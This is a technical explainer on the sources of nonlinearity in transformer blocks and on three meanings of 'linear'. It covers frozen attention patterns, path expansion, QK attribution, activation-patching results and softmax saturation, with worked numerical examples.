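# Where the nonlinearity in a transformer block comes from

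## The parts of a transformer block and three meanings of "linear"

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers, passes the vectors through a stack of blocks with the same layout, and outputs a score for every token that might come next. The main parts of each block are an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then transforms the vector at each position separately.

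Most of the arithmetic in a block is multiplication by fixed matrices, which is linear. If all of it were linear, depth would add nothing, because a chain of linear maps is equivalent to a single linear map. Three operations prevent this: the computation of attention patterns, the activation function in the MLP, and layer normalization's division of each vector by a measure of its own size. Researchers who try to work out what a trained model computes care about these three because they can analyze the rest with ordinary matrix algebra. The same researchers use "linear" for several different properties, which explains some apparent disagreements about how linear transformers are.

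### The residual stream and its two updates

Each token position has one vector, called the residual stream, that passes through every block. In the smallest GPT-2 model, this vector has 768 entries. The attention layer computes a vector and adds it to the stream, then the MLP does the same, and nothing else in the block changes the stream.

Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, set out the steps for the pre-norm design, which normalizes the vectors on their way into each layer. Write $x_i$ for the stream at position $i$ when it enters the block, $u_i$ for the stream after attention, $x_i'$ for the stream on leaving, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ for the block's two normalizations. In a model that predicts the next token, and so may look only at the current and earlier positions, the updates are:

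$$u_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}\big(N_1(x_1), \dots, N_1(x_i)\big)_i$$

$$x_i' = u_i + \mathrm{MLP}\big(N_2(u_i)\big)$$

The bare $x_i$ and $u_i$ on the right are the identity path, which carries the old vector through unchanged. The other term in each line is the update from a sublayer, which is either the attention layer or the MLP, together with the normalization before it. After the last block, the model applies one more normalization and then the matrix that produces the output scores.

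The original transformer instead added first and then normalized the sum, so everything, including the old vector, went through a nonlinear function at every step. For that reason, *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) does not consider this post-norm design a true residual network. Models in the BERT family still use post-norm, while recent generative models mostly use pre-norm. Pre-norm designs also vary. The Pythia models, which Balogh (2026) compares with GPT-2 in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, run attention and MLP in parallel, so their MLPs receive a normalized $x_i$ where the equation above has $u_i$. This changes how the operations are connected but not which operations the block contains.

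### The block, operation by operation

A map $f$ is linear if it is additive, $f(a+b) = f(a) + f(b)$, and respects scaling, $f(ca) = c\,f(a)$ for any number $c$. An affine map is a linear map plus a constant, $f(x) = Wx + b$, so it fails both conditions when $b$ is not zero. Most papers in this area call affine maps linear without comment, which is usually harmless. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the Anthropic paper that much of this vocabulary comes from, removes the constants by adding a coordinate that always equals one and folding $b$ into the matrix.

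Here is how the operations in the two update equations sort out.

| Where | Operation | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | subtract the mean of the vector's entries (LayerNorm only) | linear |
| Normalization | divide by the normalization scale | **nonlinear** |
| Normalization | multiply by a learned gain, add a learned shift | affine |
| Attention | form queries, keys and values with matrices | linear, or affine with biases |
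| Attention | multiply queries with keys, apply the softmax | **nonlinear** |
| Attention | average the values, using the pattern as weights | linear in the values for a fixed pattern |
| Attention | apply the output matrix | linear, or affine with a bias |
| MLP | apply the first matrix and bias | affine |
| MLP | apply the activation function to each hidden neuron | **nonlinear** |
| MLP | apply the second matrix and bias | affine |
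| Stream | add the update | linear |

Subtracting the mean is linear, even though the mean depends on the vector, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Elhage and colleagues point out that the subtraction removes the vector's component along one fixed direction. Dividing by the standard deviation is nonlinear. Doubling a vector also doubles its standard deviation, so the output stays the same (ignoring a tiny constant that guards against division by zero) and the division fails the scaling test.

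Attention is nonlinear even before the softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into positive weights summing to one. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, both computed from the vectors entering the layer, so doubling those vectors quadruples the score.

In an ungated MLP such as GPT-2's, the activation function is the only source of nonlinearity. Balogh shows that without it, $W_{\text{proj}}(W_{\text{fc}}x + b_{\text{fc}}) + b_{\text{proj}}$ reduces to $Ax + b$ with $A = W_{\text{proj}}W_{\text{fc}}$, so GPT-2's fourfold wider hidden layer adds nothing that a single matrix lacks. Leading models now favour gated MLPs, according to *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026). A gated MLP multiplies two projections of the same vector, one of which has passed through an activation function. This multiplication would be nonlinear even without the activation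 function, so both contribute to the MLP's nonlinearity.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a recent interpretability paper, traces influence backwards through a language model and blocks the gradient at every nonlinear component. These are the same three items: the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization denominators.

### Three questions that share a word

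Suppose someone asks whether a trained block, or one part of it, is linear. There are at least three things they could mean.

Someone who asks whether a computation is linear could be asking about **freezing**, which means running the model once on some text, recording an intermediate quantity such as an attention pattern, and treating the recorded value as a constant from then on. The question is whether the rest of the computation is linear in the input, which we can answer yes or no using algebra. If it is, the frozen map reproduces the original output exactly on the text that supplied the constant, but it isn't guaranteed to do so on other text.

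**Local linearity** concerns small changes around one input. The gradient (for vectors, the matrix of partial derivatives called the Jacobian) predicts how the output will respond to a small change, and the function is locally linear if the actual response matches. Every smooth function passes this test if the change is small enough, so it is more useful to know how large the change can be before the prediction fails. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) proves that a stack of attention layers with residual connections is affine to first order around any input, and concludes that the MLP's activation function supplies a curvature that attention cannot. This conclusion does not follow from the proof, because an MLP with a smooth activation function is also affine to first order, and softmax attention also has higher-order terms. Those terms are why the attention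 stack is not affine globally, as the paper acknowledges.

The third meaning is a **linear surrogate**, a single affine map fitted to imitate a component over many inputs. Balogh records 10,000 input vectors of an MLP and the matching outputs, then solves for the $W$ and $b$ that minimize the squared error, with a slight penalty on large weights. The fit is usually measured by $R^2$, the share of the output's variance that the surrogate reproduces. Another measure is how much worse the model's predictions get when the surrogate replaces the MLP. Both measures depend on the set of inputs as well as the component. For Gaussian (bell-shaped) inputs, no fitting is needed, because *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives formulas for the best approximation directly from the weights.

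### One function, three answers

The function $f(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, called Swish, is the activation function in many current models and is simple enough to check by hand. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases. So $f$ stays near zero for very negative $x$ and approaches $x$ for large positive $x$, and its graph bends in between.

At $x = 2$, the sigmoid is 0.881. Holding it fixed at that value produces the function $0.881x$, which passes both tests for linearity and gives exactly the right output at $x = 2$.

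The derivative at 2 is a different number, 1.091. By the product rule, the derivative is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x) + x\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)(1 - \mathrm{sigmoid}(x))$, which equals $0.881 + 0.210$ at $x = 2$. The extra 0.210 arises because the sigmoid changes with $x$, and freezing sets that change to zero. The tangent line is $1.091x - 0.420$.

Fitting a surrogate requires choosing a distribution of inputs. If $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, the best affine fit to $f(x)$ is $0.5x + 0.207$, with an $R^2$ of about 0.80. The slope is one half for any distribution symmetric about zero, because $f(x) - f(-x) = x$.

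| Input | $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ | Frozen at 2 | Tangent at 2 | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.238 | −1.762 | −2.602 | −0.793 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.420 | 0.207 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.207 |
| 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.850 | 1.871 | 1.257 |

A step of 0.1 away from 2 gives the frozen version an error of 0.021, roughly ninety times the tangent's. At −2 both have large errors. The surrogate is not exact at any of the four inputs, but it has the smallest error at −2 because it was fitted to that side of the curve as well. Its $R^2$ approaches 1 as the normal distribution narrows towards zero and falls towards 0.73 as the distribution widens. Whether Swish counts as linear therefore depends on the meaning of "linear". The frozen version matches it exactly at one point, the tangent approximates it well for small steps, and the surrogate fits it with an $R^2$ between 0.73 and 1,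 depending on the data.

Freezing and local linearity are easy to confuse because they coincide for ReLU, an older activation function. ReLU outputs $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise, so it is $x$ times a switch that is either 1 or 0. If the switch is frozen, the remaining slope is also the derivative, and it stays correct until the switch flips. With a smooth gate, the slope that remains after freezing is generally not the derivative. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) took a method from image-denoising networks built on ReLU and applied it to language models with smooth gates, freezing the gates, the attention patterns and the normalization scales. The resulting matrices reproduced each model's output almost perfectly. But the paper states that the match holds only at that input and not in its neighbourhood, which is close to the opposite of what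 "locally linear" normally means. The version published that October, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025), uses the better term "pointwise linear".

Both versions also report that multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input fails to reproduce the output. In the scalar example, 1.091 times 2 is 2.182, well above the true 1.762, because the multiplication drops the tangent line's constant of −0.420. The difference between linear and affine does matter here. Ameisen and colleagues liken their partly frozen model to a Taylor approximation around a point. That comparison needs some care, because a frozen model, unlike a first-order Taylor approximation, generally doesn't get the slope right.

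### Does adding make the stream linear?

The residual stream is a running sum, and Elhage and colleagues write that it has "a deeply linear structure". John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, objects to this description in an undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, and asks what the stream is supposed to be linear *in*. A late stream vector is the sum of all the updates below it, each with weight one, so it is linear in those updates. But if someone adds a vector $v$ to the stream halfway up the stack, every sublayer above that point receives a different input and produces a different update. Because the MLPs and normalizations respond nonlinearly, the late vector does not shift by $v$ or by any simple function of $v$.

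Hewitt then argues that every neural network would count as linear in this sense. Even in a network with no residual connections, the latest activation is a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with weight one on the last layer and zero on the others.

Hewitt rejects the idea that the transformer architecture guarantees that methods such as the logit lens and steering vectors will work. The logit lens applies a model's output matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer, to see which token the model would predict at that stage. Steering vectors are fixed vectors that researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour. Hewitt accepts that such methods often work to some extent, and suspects that training with residual connections makes additive solutions easy to learn.

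This argument is correct about inputs and outputs, and it doesn't conflict with the narrower claim by Elhage and colleagues, which concerns how sublayers read from the stream and write to it. A sublayer begins by multiplying the stream by a matrix $W_I$ (normalization aside) and ends by adding the product of another matrix, $W_O$, with its internal activations. The product $W_I W_O$ of a later sublayer's input matrix and an earlier one's output matrix therefore describes a direct connection between them, regardless of how many blocks are in between. In Hewitt's plain network, by contrast, a signal from layer 1 can reach layer 3 only through the nonlinearity of layer 2. With attention patterns fixed, the paths through attention heads are also linear. Elhage and colleagues set normalization aside as a variable rescaling, and say that the MLP's activation function rules out treating paths through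 the MLP the same way.

The two sides describe different effects of $v$. Its direct effect on what a later sublayer reads is $W_I v$, up to that sublayer's normalization scale. Its total effect also includes the changes it causes in the outputs of everything in between, and the additive structure gives no formula for those changes. Hewitt is right that steering depends on the total effect.

His case against "linear writes" is weaker because it assumes a normalization after the MLP's second matrix, which would make the update a nonlinear function of the hidden activations. The pre-norm block above has no normalization there, so the update is an affine function of those activations. Some models do normalize a sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream, and his objection holds for them.

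Addition also complicates measurement, because a surrogate for a whole block can score almost perfectly just by copying its input. The update therefore has to be measured apart from the identity path. If the update's squared size is one percent of the block output's, copying the input scores 0.99, however nonlinear the update is. Such small updates are common. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B the stream's length grows rapidly with depth, and the updates shrink relative to it until the last few layers. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2024) found scores near 0.99 between successive layers of several model families, but clearly lower scores with the identity path subtracted. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) fitted surrogates to the MLP's output alone and found $R^2$ values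 from 0.22 to 0.996 across the twelve blocks of GPT-2.

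## Attention with its pattern held fixed

An attention head uses queries, keys and the softmax to compute its attention pattern, which sets how much it reads from each position, and uses the value and output matrices to determine what it copies from there. Only the pattern depends nonlinearly on the input, so treating it as a constant makes the head a linear map and lets us write an attention-only model as a sum of matrix products. The resulting formula does not show why a head attends where it does.

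### One head as two multiplications

Let $x_j$ be the vector that the attention layer receives at position $j$, after normalization, and let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that a head working at position $i$ puts on position $j$. The head forms a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ at every position, averages the values with the pattern to get $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and outputs $h_i = W_O r_i$. Substituting gives

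$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The numbers $A_{ij}$ mix vectors across positions, scaling every component of a vector equally. The matrix $W_O W_V$ transforms each vector in the same way for every pair of positions. Elhage and colleagues write the head as the tensor product of these two operations, $A \otimes W_O W_V$. When $A is constant, adding or scaling the inputs $x_j$ adds or scales the outputs, so the head is linear. The layer sums its heads' outputs, so it is also linear, or affine if its matrices have biases. *DifFRACT* (2026) also holds the attention pattern constant to trace circuits in diffusion models, which turns each attention block into an affine map.

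Take two tokens with two-entry vectors, $x_1 = (2, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0, 4)$, and let

$$W_O W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix sends $x_1$ to $(0, 4)$ and $x_2$ to $(4, 0)$. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its weight is always 1 and its output is $(0, 4)$. Suppose the attention scores at position 2 are $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for token 1 and 0 for token 2. The softmax exponentiates them to 3 and 1 and divides by the sum, which gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The output at position 2 is $0.75\,(0,4) + 0.25\,(4,0) = (1, 3)$.

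Here is what happens at position 2 when the input changes.

| Input | Live weights | Live output | Output with weights frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.75, 0.25 | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| $x_1$ times 1.5 | 0.84, 0.16 | (0.65, 5.03) | (1, 4.5) |
| both vectors doubled | 0.99, 0.01 | (0.10, 7.90) | (2, 6) |

The frozen head doubles its output when the input doubles. In the live head, the score of 1.10 quadruples, token 2 loses nearly all of its weight, and the first entry of the output shrinks even though every input grew.

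### Running the model twice

Elhage and colleagues extend this to a whole model with a thought experiment in which an attention-only model without normalization runs twice. The second run reuses every head's attention pattern from the first, so its output scores, or logits, are a linear function of the tokens.

To see this for one layer, write each token as a vector $t_j$ with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns it into the initial stream vector, and $W_U$ turns the final stream vector into logits. With $W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^h$ for head $h$, multiplying out gives

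$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j$$

Each term is a path from a token to the output, so the technique is called path expansion. The term $W_U W_E\, t_i$ is the direct path. It involves only the current token, so it can contribute only statistics about word pairs, such as "Obama" following "Barack". Every other term takes a token at position $j$ through one head. The matrix in that term has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, or about 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 tokens. Each entry is the amount by which attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of a possible next token. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, making the tokens they attended to more likely to come next.

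The split between pattern and value path also explains some odd errors. The pattern depends on the source token and the current token, while the value path depends on the source token and the predicted token, so no part of a single head uses all three tokens together. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

With a second layer, the part between the embedding and the output matrix becomes a product:

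$$\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_{h_2} A^{h_2} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_2}\Big)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_{h_1} A^{h_1} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_1}\Big)$$

Expanding it gives the direct path, one path through each head in either layer, and one path through each pair of heads, with one head from each layer. A pair contributes $(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}) \otimes (W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1})$, which has the same form as a single head, with its own pattern and value path. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head reads from the token two positions back.

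Two layers of 12 heads have 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 paths. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 such layers, and even without its MLPs it would have $13^{12}$ paths, about 23 trillion. So the expansion is practical only if most long paths hardly matter.

Elhage and colleagues tested this in a two-layer model, again freezing the recorded patterns. They first saved each head's output and added zeros to the stream in its place, so the loss reflected only the direct path. On the next run they added the saved outputs, which the heads had computed from bare token embeddings, and this brought in all the single-head paths. A further run brought in the paths through pairs of heads. These improved the loss only slightly, though the researchers warn that they may matter more in larger models.

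In a model with normalization, path expansion still works if we freeze the normalization scales along with the attention pattern. The expansion stops at the MLP's activation function, but in a one-layer model the input to each hidden neuron is still a sum over paths from the tokens.

### What the frozen pattern leaves out

An earlier head can influence a later one through the later head's query, key or value matrix, each of which reads from the residual stream. When the value matrix reads the earlier head's output, the two heads form a virtual head. Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition. When the query or key matrix reads that output (Q-composition and K-composition), the earlier head changes where the later one attends. Freezing the attention pattern preserves V-composition, because that is a product of fixed matrices, but removes Q- and K-composition, because a constant pattern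 does not depend on the earlier head's output.

Induction heads show how much this can matter. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Consider a text that mentions "Aunt Sally", continues for a while and then ends in "Aunt". The simplest version of the mechanism needs two heads:

1. In an early layer, a head that attends to the previous token works at "Sally", reads "Aunt" there and writes this into the stream at "Sally".
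2. In a later layer, the induction head's key at "Sally" contains the information that "Aunt" came before. Its query at the final "Aunt" matches that key, so the attention score is high.
3. The induction head's value path copies "Sally" to the final position and raises its logit.

The frozen model contains the third step in full, as a path from "Sally" to the logit of "Sally" multiplied by a recorded attention weight of, say, 0.9. It reduces the matching in the second step to that constant. Replacing the first "Aunt" with "Uncle" leaves the weight at 0.9 in the frozen model, so the induction head still copies "Sally". In the live model, the key no longer matches the query, so the head attends to other tokens. A gradient can also understate the effect of the first "Aunt", because the softmax is saturated when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token.

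In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the second layer mainly performed K-composition of this kind. The induction heads worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where word statistics don't help. Elhage and colleagues later found that a software bug had hidden some of the composition in that model. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the two-head account describes the smallest version of the circuit.

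### Attention scores as sums over feature pairs

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the core remaining problem in understanding attention is explaining why models attend where they do. They tried to train matched pairs of query and key features whose products would reproduce a head's attention pattern. The simplest version did not match the patterns well with a reasonable number of active features, and roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of its performance.

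*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) took a more direct approach that needs no new model of the patterns. The same group's earlier attribution graphs, which trace an output back through interpretable features, had relied on frozen patterns. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a strong edge from "Sally" in the prompt to "Sally" in the output, but it did not show why the model had attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

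Their method, QK attribution, starts from the score before the softmax. Leaving out the constant scaling, the score between a query position $q$ and a key position $k$ is $x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_k$, which is linear in either vector when the other is constant. Now write each stream vector as a weighted sum of features, $x_q = \sum_m a_m f_m + e_q$ and $x_k = \sum_n b_n f_n + e_k$. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that researchers train to rebuild stream vectors from a few entries of a large dictionary. The terms $e_q$ and $e_k$ hold its constant and its error. Multiplying out gives

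$$x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_k = \sum_m \sum_n a_m b_n\, f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_n + (\text{terms with } e_q \text{ or } e_k)$$

The attention score is a sum of terms, each the product of one query-side feature and one key-side feature. Writing it this way requires linearizing any normalization before the query and key matrices. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which make the combined query-key matrix depend on the tokens' positions, so part of the score comes from position rather than from the residual stream.

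In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, this revealed features for the name of an aunt or uncle on the "Sally" token. The researchers removed these features from the key side, but only in the score computations of the heads that carried the edge, about 3–10% of all heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. When they also froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They suspect that without this freezing, later heads start attending to "Sally" when the usual ones stop. If so, an experiment with frozen patterns can make a set of heads look more essential than it is.

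It can also matter which head carries an edge. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the relevant features received strong input from fairly generic features on the word "banana", which did not clearly explain the different answers. The difference was in which heads carried this input. One group of heads attends from the colour to the noun when the two fit, and another does so when they clash. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads flipped the answer to "No".

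Kamath and colleagues split each edge into one term per head to find which heads contribute to it. Each term is the product of the two feature activations, the effect of the head's value path on the features' directions, and the head's attention weight. Because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, they place features at every layer, so that no edge passes through more than one attention layer. However, edges through MLPs are then no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. Edges can also involve many heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared GPT-2 with a model trained to attend sparsely. Accounting for 90% of the attribution along an edge took on average 3.4 times fewer heads, and 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs, in the sparse model.

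QK attribution explains attention scores, but the attention pattern also depends on how each score compares with the scores at other positions. In the two-token example, a score of 1.10 led to a weight of 0.75 only because the competing score was 0. If both scores had been 1.10, the weight would have been 0.5. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those competing scores but have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter.

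An attention score can also be split by subspace rather than by dictionary feature. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) projects the query onto a few low-dimensional subspaces, one for each property of interest, and computes each property's share of the score. Some of the score remains unexplained, and if the subspaces overlap, the shares depend on the order of projection.

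A change in a score also splits exactly into a key part and a query part. If the key changes from $k$ to $k + \Delta k$ and the query from $q$ to $q + \Delta q$, the score changes by $\Delta k^\top (q + \Delta q) + k^\top \Delta q$. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses this identity to determine whether a vector injected into the stream acts on a head's keys or on its queries. Over the full context, the two effects on the pattern were of similar size, with query-to-key ratios between 0.63 and 1.63. Counting the joint term $\Delta k^\top \Delta q$ in the key part is a convention, and it affects the comparison.

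### How much of an effect runs through the patterns

How much we lose by freezing attention patterns depends on how much they would have changed. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026, *Whose Effect Is It?*) measured this with activation patching. They ran a model on two sentences that usually differ in a word or two, such as a positive and a negative movie review. They then copied the whole stream vector at one position and layer from one run into the other and measured the change in the log odds between the two answers. They repeated the patch while holding every attention pattern from the next block onward at its value in the unpatched run. MLPs and normalizations were still recomputed, so comparing the two patches isolates the contribution of changing patterns but does not test whether the model is linear.

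The experiment covered six models of 124 million to 1 billion parameters: GPT-2 small, three sizes of Pythia, SmolLM2-360M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. The 78 tasks involved grammar, sentiment, facts and names. With the attention patterns frozen, whole-state patching kept 0.90 of its effect, summed over 18,221 combinations of task, model, position and layer. So in these settings, most of a patched vector's effect on the output did not require any head to change where it attended.

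The results were different for directions learned by distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a single direction in the residual stream so that copying only the component along it pushes the output towards the other answer. Freezing the attention patterns removed 39% of the summed effect of these directions. At 4,300 locations where copying the whole vector had no significant positive effect, freezing removed 75%, although most of the effects there were small even before freezing. In one movie review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole vector at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 produced about a tenth of the effect of swapping the entire sentence. Copying only the component along the learned direction produced 86% of the sentence-swap effect, but only 9% once the patterns were frozen.

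Copying part of a vector from one run to another can redirect attention even when copying the whole vector doesn't. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two runs' vectors, and let $a$ be the gradient of a head's attention score with respect to the vector. To first order, copying the whole vector changes the score by $a^\top \Delta$, while copying only the component along a unit direction $d$ changes it by $(a^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$. If $a$ and $\Delta$ are perpendicular, copying the whole vector leaves the score unchanged, but copying along the direction halfway between them changes it by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a \rVert \lVert \Delta \rVert$, because that direction has a component along both. The formula shows how the effect can arise, but it predicted where the effect arises in practice no better than simple measures such as the size of $\Delta$.

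The figure of 0.90 may not apply to other tasks. It is a ratio of sums, so locations with large effects dominate it, including the last block's output at the final position, where freezing attention cannot remove anything because no attention follows. The sentences in each pair were mostly short and nearly identical, so the heads probably attended to similar places in both. All six models were small base models, and the additional mapping inside four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters covered only three grammatical tasks.

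In Tanyel and Ayvaz's breakdown for the learned directions, the share that runs through attention also varies a lot by task. Depending on the model, freezing removed a median of 0.57–0.72 of the directions' effect on two types of grammatical dependency: words like "any" that need a negative such as "no", and question words that stand in for a missing phrase later in the sentence. For agreement tasks, such as matching a verb to its subject, it removed 0.16–0.26.

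Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found a case near the opposite extreme. They studied Ouro-2.6B, a language model that applies the same layers several times in a row. In their test texts, people pass a letter along, and the model must name who holds it after a given number of transfers. For eight transfers, their lightly fine-tuned model answered none of 256 questions correctly. With a trained linear layer adjusting the stream between passes, it answered 251 correctly. Copying only the attention patterns of sixteen heads from the adjusted run into the unadjusted one gave 248 correct answers, and copying the unadjusted patterns into the adjusted run gave zero.

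This adjustment was trained, so it resembles a DAS direction more than a whole-state patch. The effect was also only partial in the small graph-walking models, where the same transplant raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%. Still, the letter task depends on which transfer the model reads, and the attention patterns determine that. Freezing the patterns at their unadjusted values removed the adjustment's entire benefit.

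## How queries, keys and the softmax make attention nonlinear

Computing the attention pattern involves two nonlinear steps. The first multiplies queries with keys to produce scores. The second, the softmax, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of them all, so raising one position's score lowers the weights of the others.

### A cubic function, even without the softmax

Suppose a head used its scores directly as weights. Leaving out the constant scaling, its output at position $i$ would be

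$$h_i = \sum_j \big(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\big)\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Without the softmax, the input enters each term three times, through the query, the key and the value, so doubling every input vector multiplies the output by eight. In the two-token example from the previous section, the scores at position 2 were 1.10 and 0, so the output there would be $1.10\,(0,4) = (0, 4.39)$. Doubling the input would change it to $(0, 35.2)$.

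Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, study this version because it is a polynomial, so they can use tools from algebraic geometry. They note that a stack of $l$ such layers has degree $3^l$ in its input. The degree is 531,441 for twelve layers, the depth of the smallest GPT-2.

Doubling is a convenient test, but in a pre-norm model the normalization before the layer cancels any rescaling of a whole vector. The cubic form matters more when vectors change direction, which can change the query, key and value together. If the score's two factors and the value each grow by 10%, their product grows by 33.1%, while a first-order approximation gives 30%. If all three double, the product is eight times as large, while the approximation gives four.

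Some linearity survives. We can rearrange the sum so that everything from the context sits in one matrix:

$$h_i = W_O W_V \Big(\sum_j x_j x_j^\top\Big) W_K^\top W_Q\, x_i$$

Without a softmax, an attention head builds a matrix from the text and multiplies the current token's vector $x_i$ by it. For a given context, the output is linear in $x_i$ except for the term in which position $i$ attends to itself. This form also takes less compute, because the head can update the matrix by adding one term per token, whereas a head with a softmax has to compare every pair of positions separately.

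### What ReLU attention shares with softmax attention

Lai, Lim and Liu (2024), in *Attention Is a Smoothed Cubic Spline*, put a ReLU in place of the softmax and prove that the attention layer is then a cubic spline. A spline is a continuous function made of polynomial pieces, and in a cubic one the pieces have degree three at most. The proof is short:

1. Queries and keys are affine functions of the input, so each score is a quadratic polynomial.
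2. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, so the weights have quadratic pieces.
3. The values are affine too, and multiplying the weights by them raises the degree to three.

The pieces meet where a score crosses zero, where the head starts or stops attending to a position. An MLP with ReLU is piecewise linear and does not raise the degree, so $t$ blocks form a spline of degree at most $3^t$. This result covers residual connections but not layer normalization. If a 1956 conjecture by Garrett Birkhoff and Richard Pierce holds, ReLU transformers can also represent every spline.

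Lai and colleagues don't claim that the softmax is the natural smooth replacement for ReLU. ReLU treats each score separately, while the softmax weights depend only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score therefore leaves the softmax weights unchanged but generally changes the ReLU weights. The softmax also limits how fast the output can grow. Its weights are positive and sum to one, so the head always outputs a weighted average of its values (times the output matrix). When the input doubled in the two-token example, the larger entry of the live output grew from 3 to 7.90. Without a softmax, the output would have grown eightfold.

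How much the exact exponential matters seems to depend on how many layers replace it. *Rethinking Attention* (2024) reports that scaled powers of the scores can perform comparably to the softmax, even though the resulting weights can be negative and need not sum to one. In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) trained language models of about 500 million parameters with a second-order Taylor expansion in place of the exponential. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the mean negative log-probability of the correct next token (lower is better). On WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity rose from 38.1 to 47.9 when every layer used the expansion, but only to 39.4 when every other layer did.

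### The softmax derivative and saturation

Let $s_j$ be the score for position $j$ and $a_j = e^{s_j} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$ its weight. Raising $s_j$ increases both the numerator and the denominator of $a_j$, while raising another score $s_k$ increases only the denominator. The quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_j} = a_j(1 - a_j), \qquad \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_k} = -a_j a_k \quad (k \neq j)$$

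or, as a matrix,

$$J = \mathrm{diag}(a) - a a^\top$$

The negative entries are the competition between positions: whatever weight one position gains, the others lose. The effect on the head is easier to see in the averaged value $r = \sum_j a_j v_j$, whose derivative is

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial s_k} = a_k (v_k - r)$$

Raising a position's score moves the average towards that position's value, in proportion to the weight the position already has. The effect is therefore small when the position has almost no weight, and also when it has nearly all the weight, because the average is then already close to its value.

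A head with nearly all its weight on one position is saturated. If one weight were exactly 1, $J$ would be zero, and *Echo* (2026) proves that the head's output would then have no gradient with respect to the query. Finite scores can bring a weight close to 1 but never exactly to 1. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) shows that the norm of $J$ is at most $2(1 - a_{\max})$, where $a_{\max}$ is the largest weight. Large query and key matrices can push this norm towards zero even when the inputs are bounded, which *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) suggests as a cause of unstable training.

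With only two positions, the weight $a$ on the first is the sigmoid of the gap between the scores (the first score minus the second), and its slope with respect to the gap is $a(1-a)$. At a gap of 6, the weight is 0.9975 and the slope is 0.0025.

| New gap | New weight | Actual change | Change predicted by the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.0000 | +0.0025 | +0.0197 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | −0.0042 | −0.0025 |
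| 2 | 0.8808 | −0.117 | −0.010 |
| −2 | 0.1192 | −0.878 | −0.020 |

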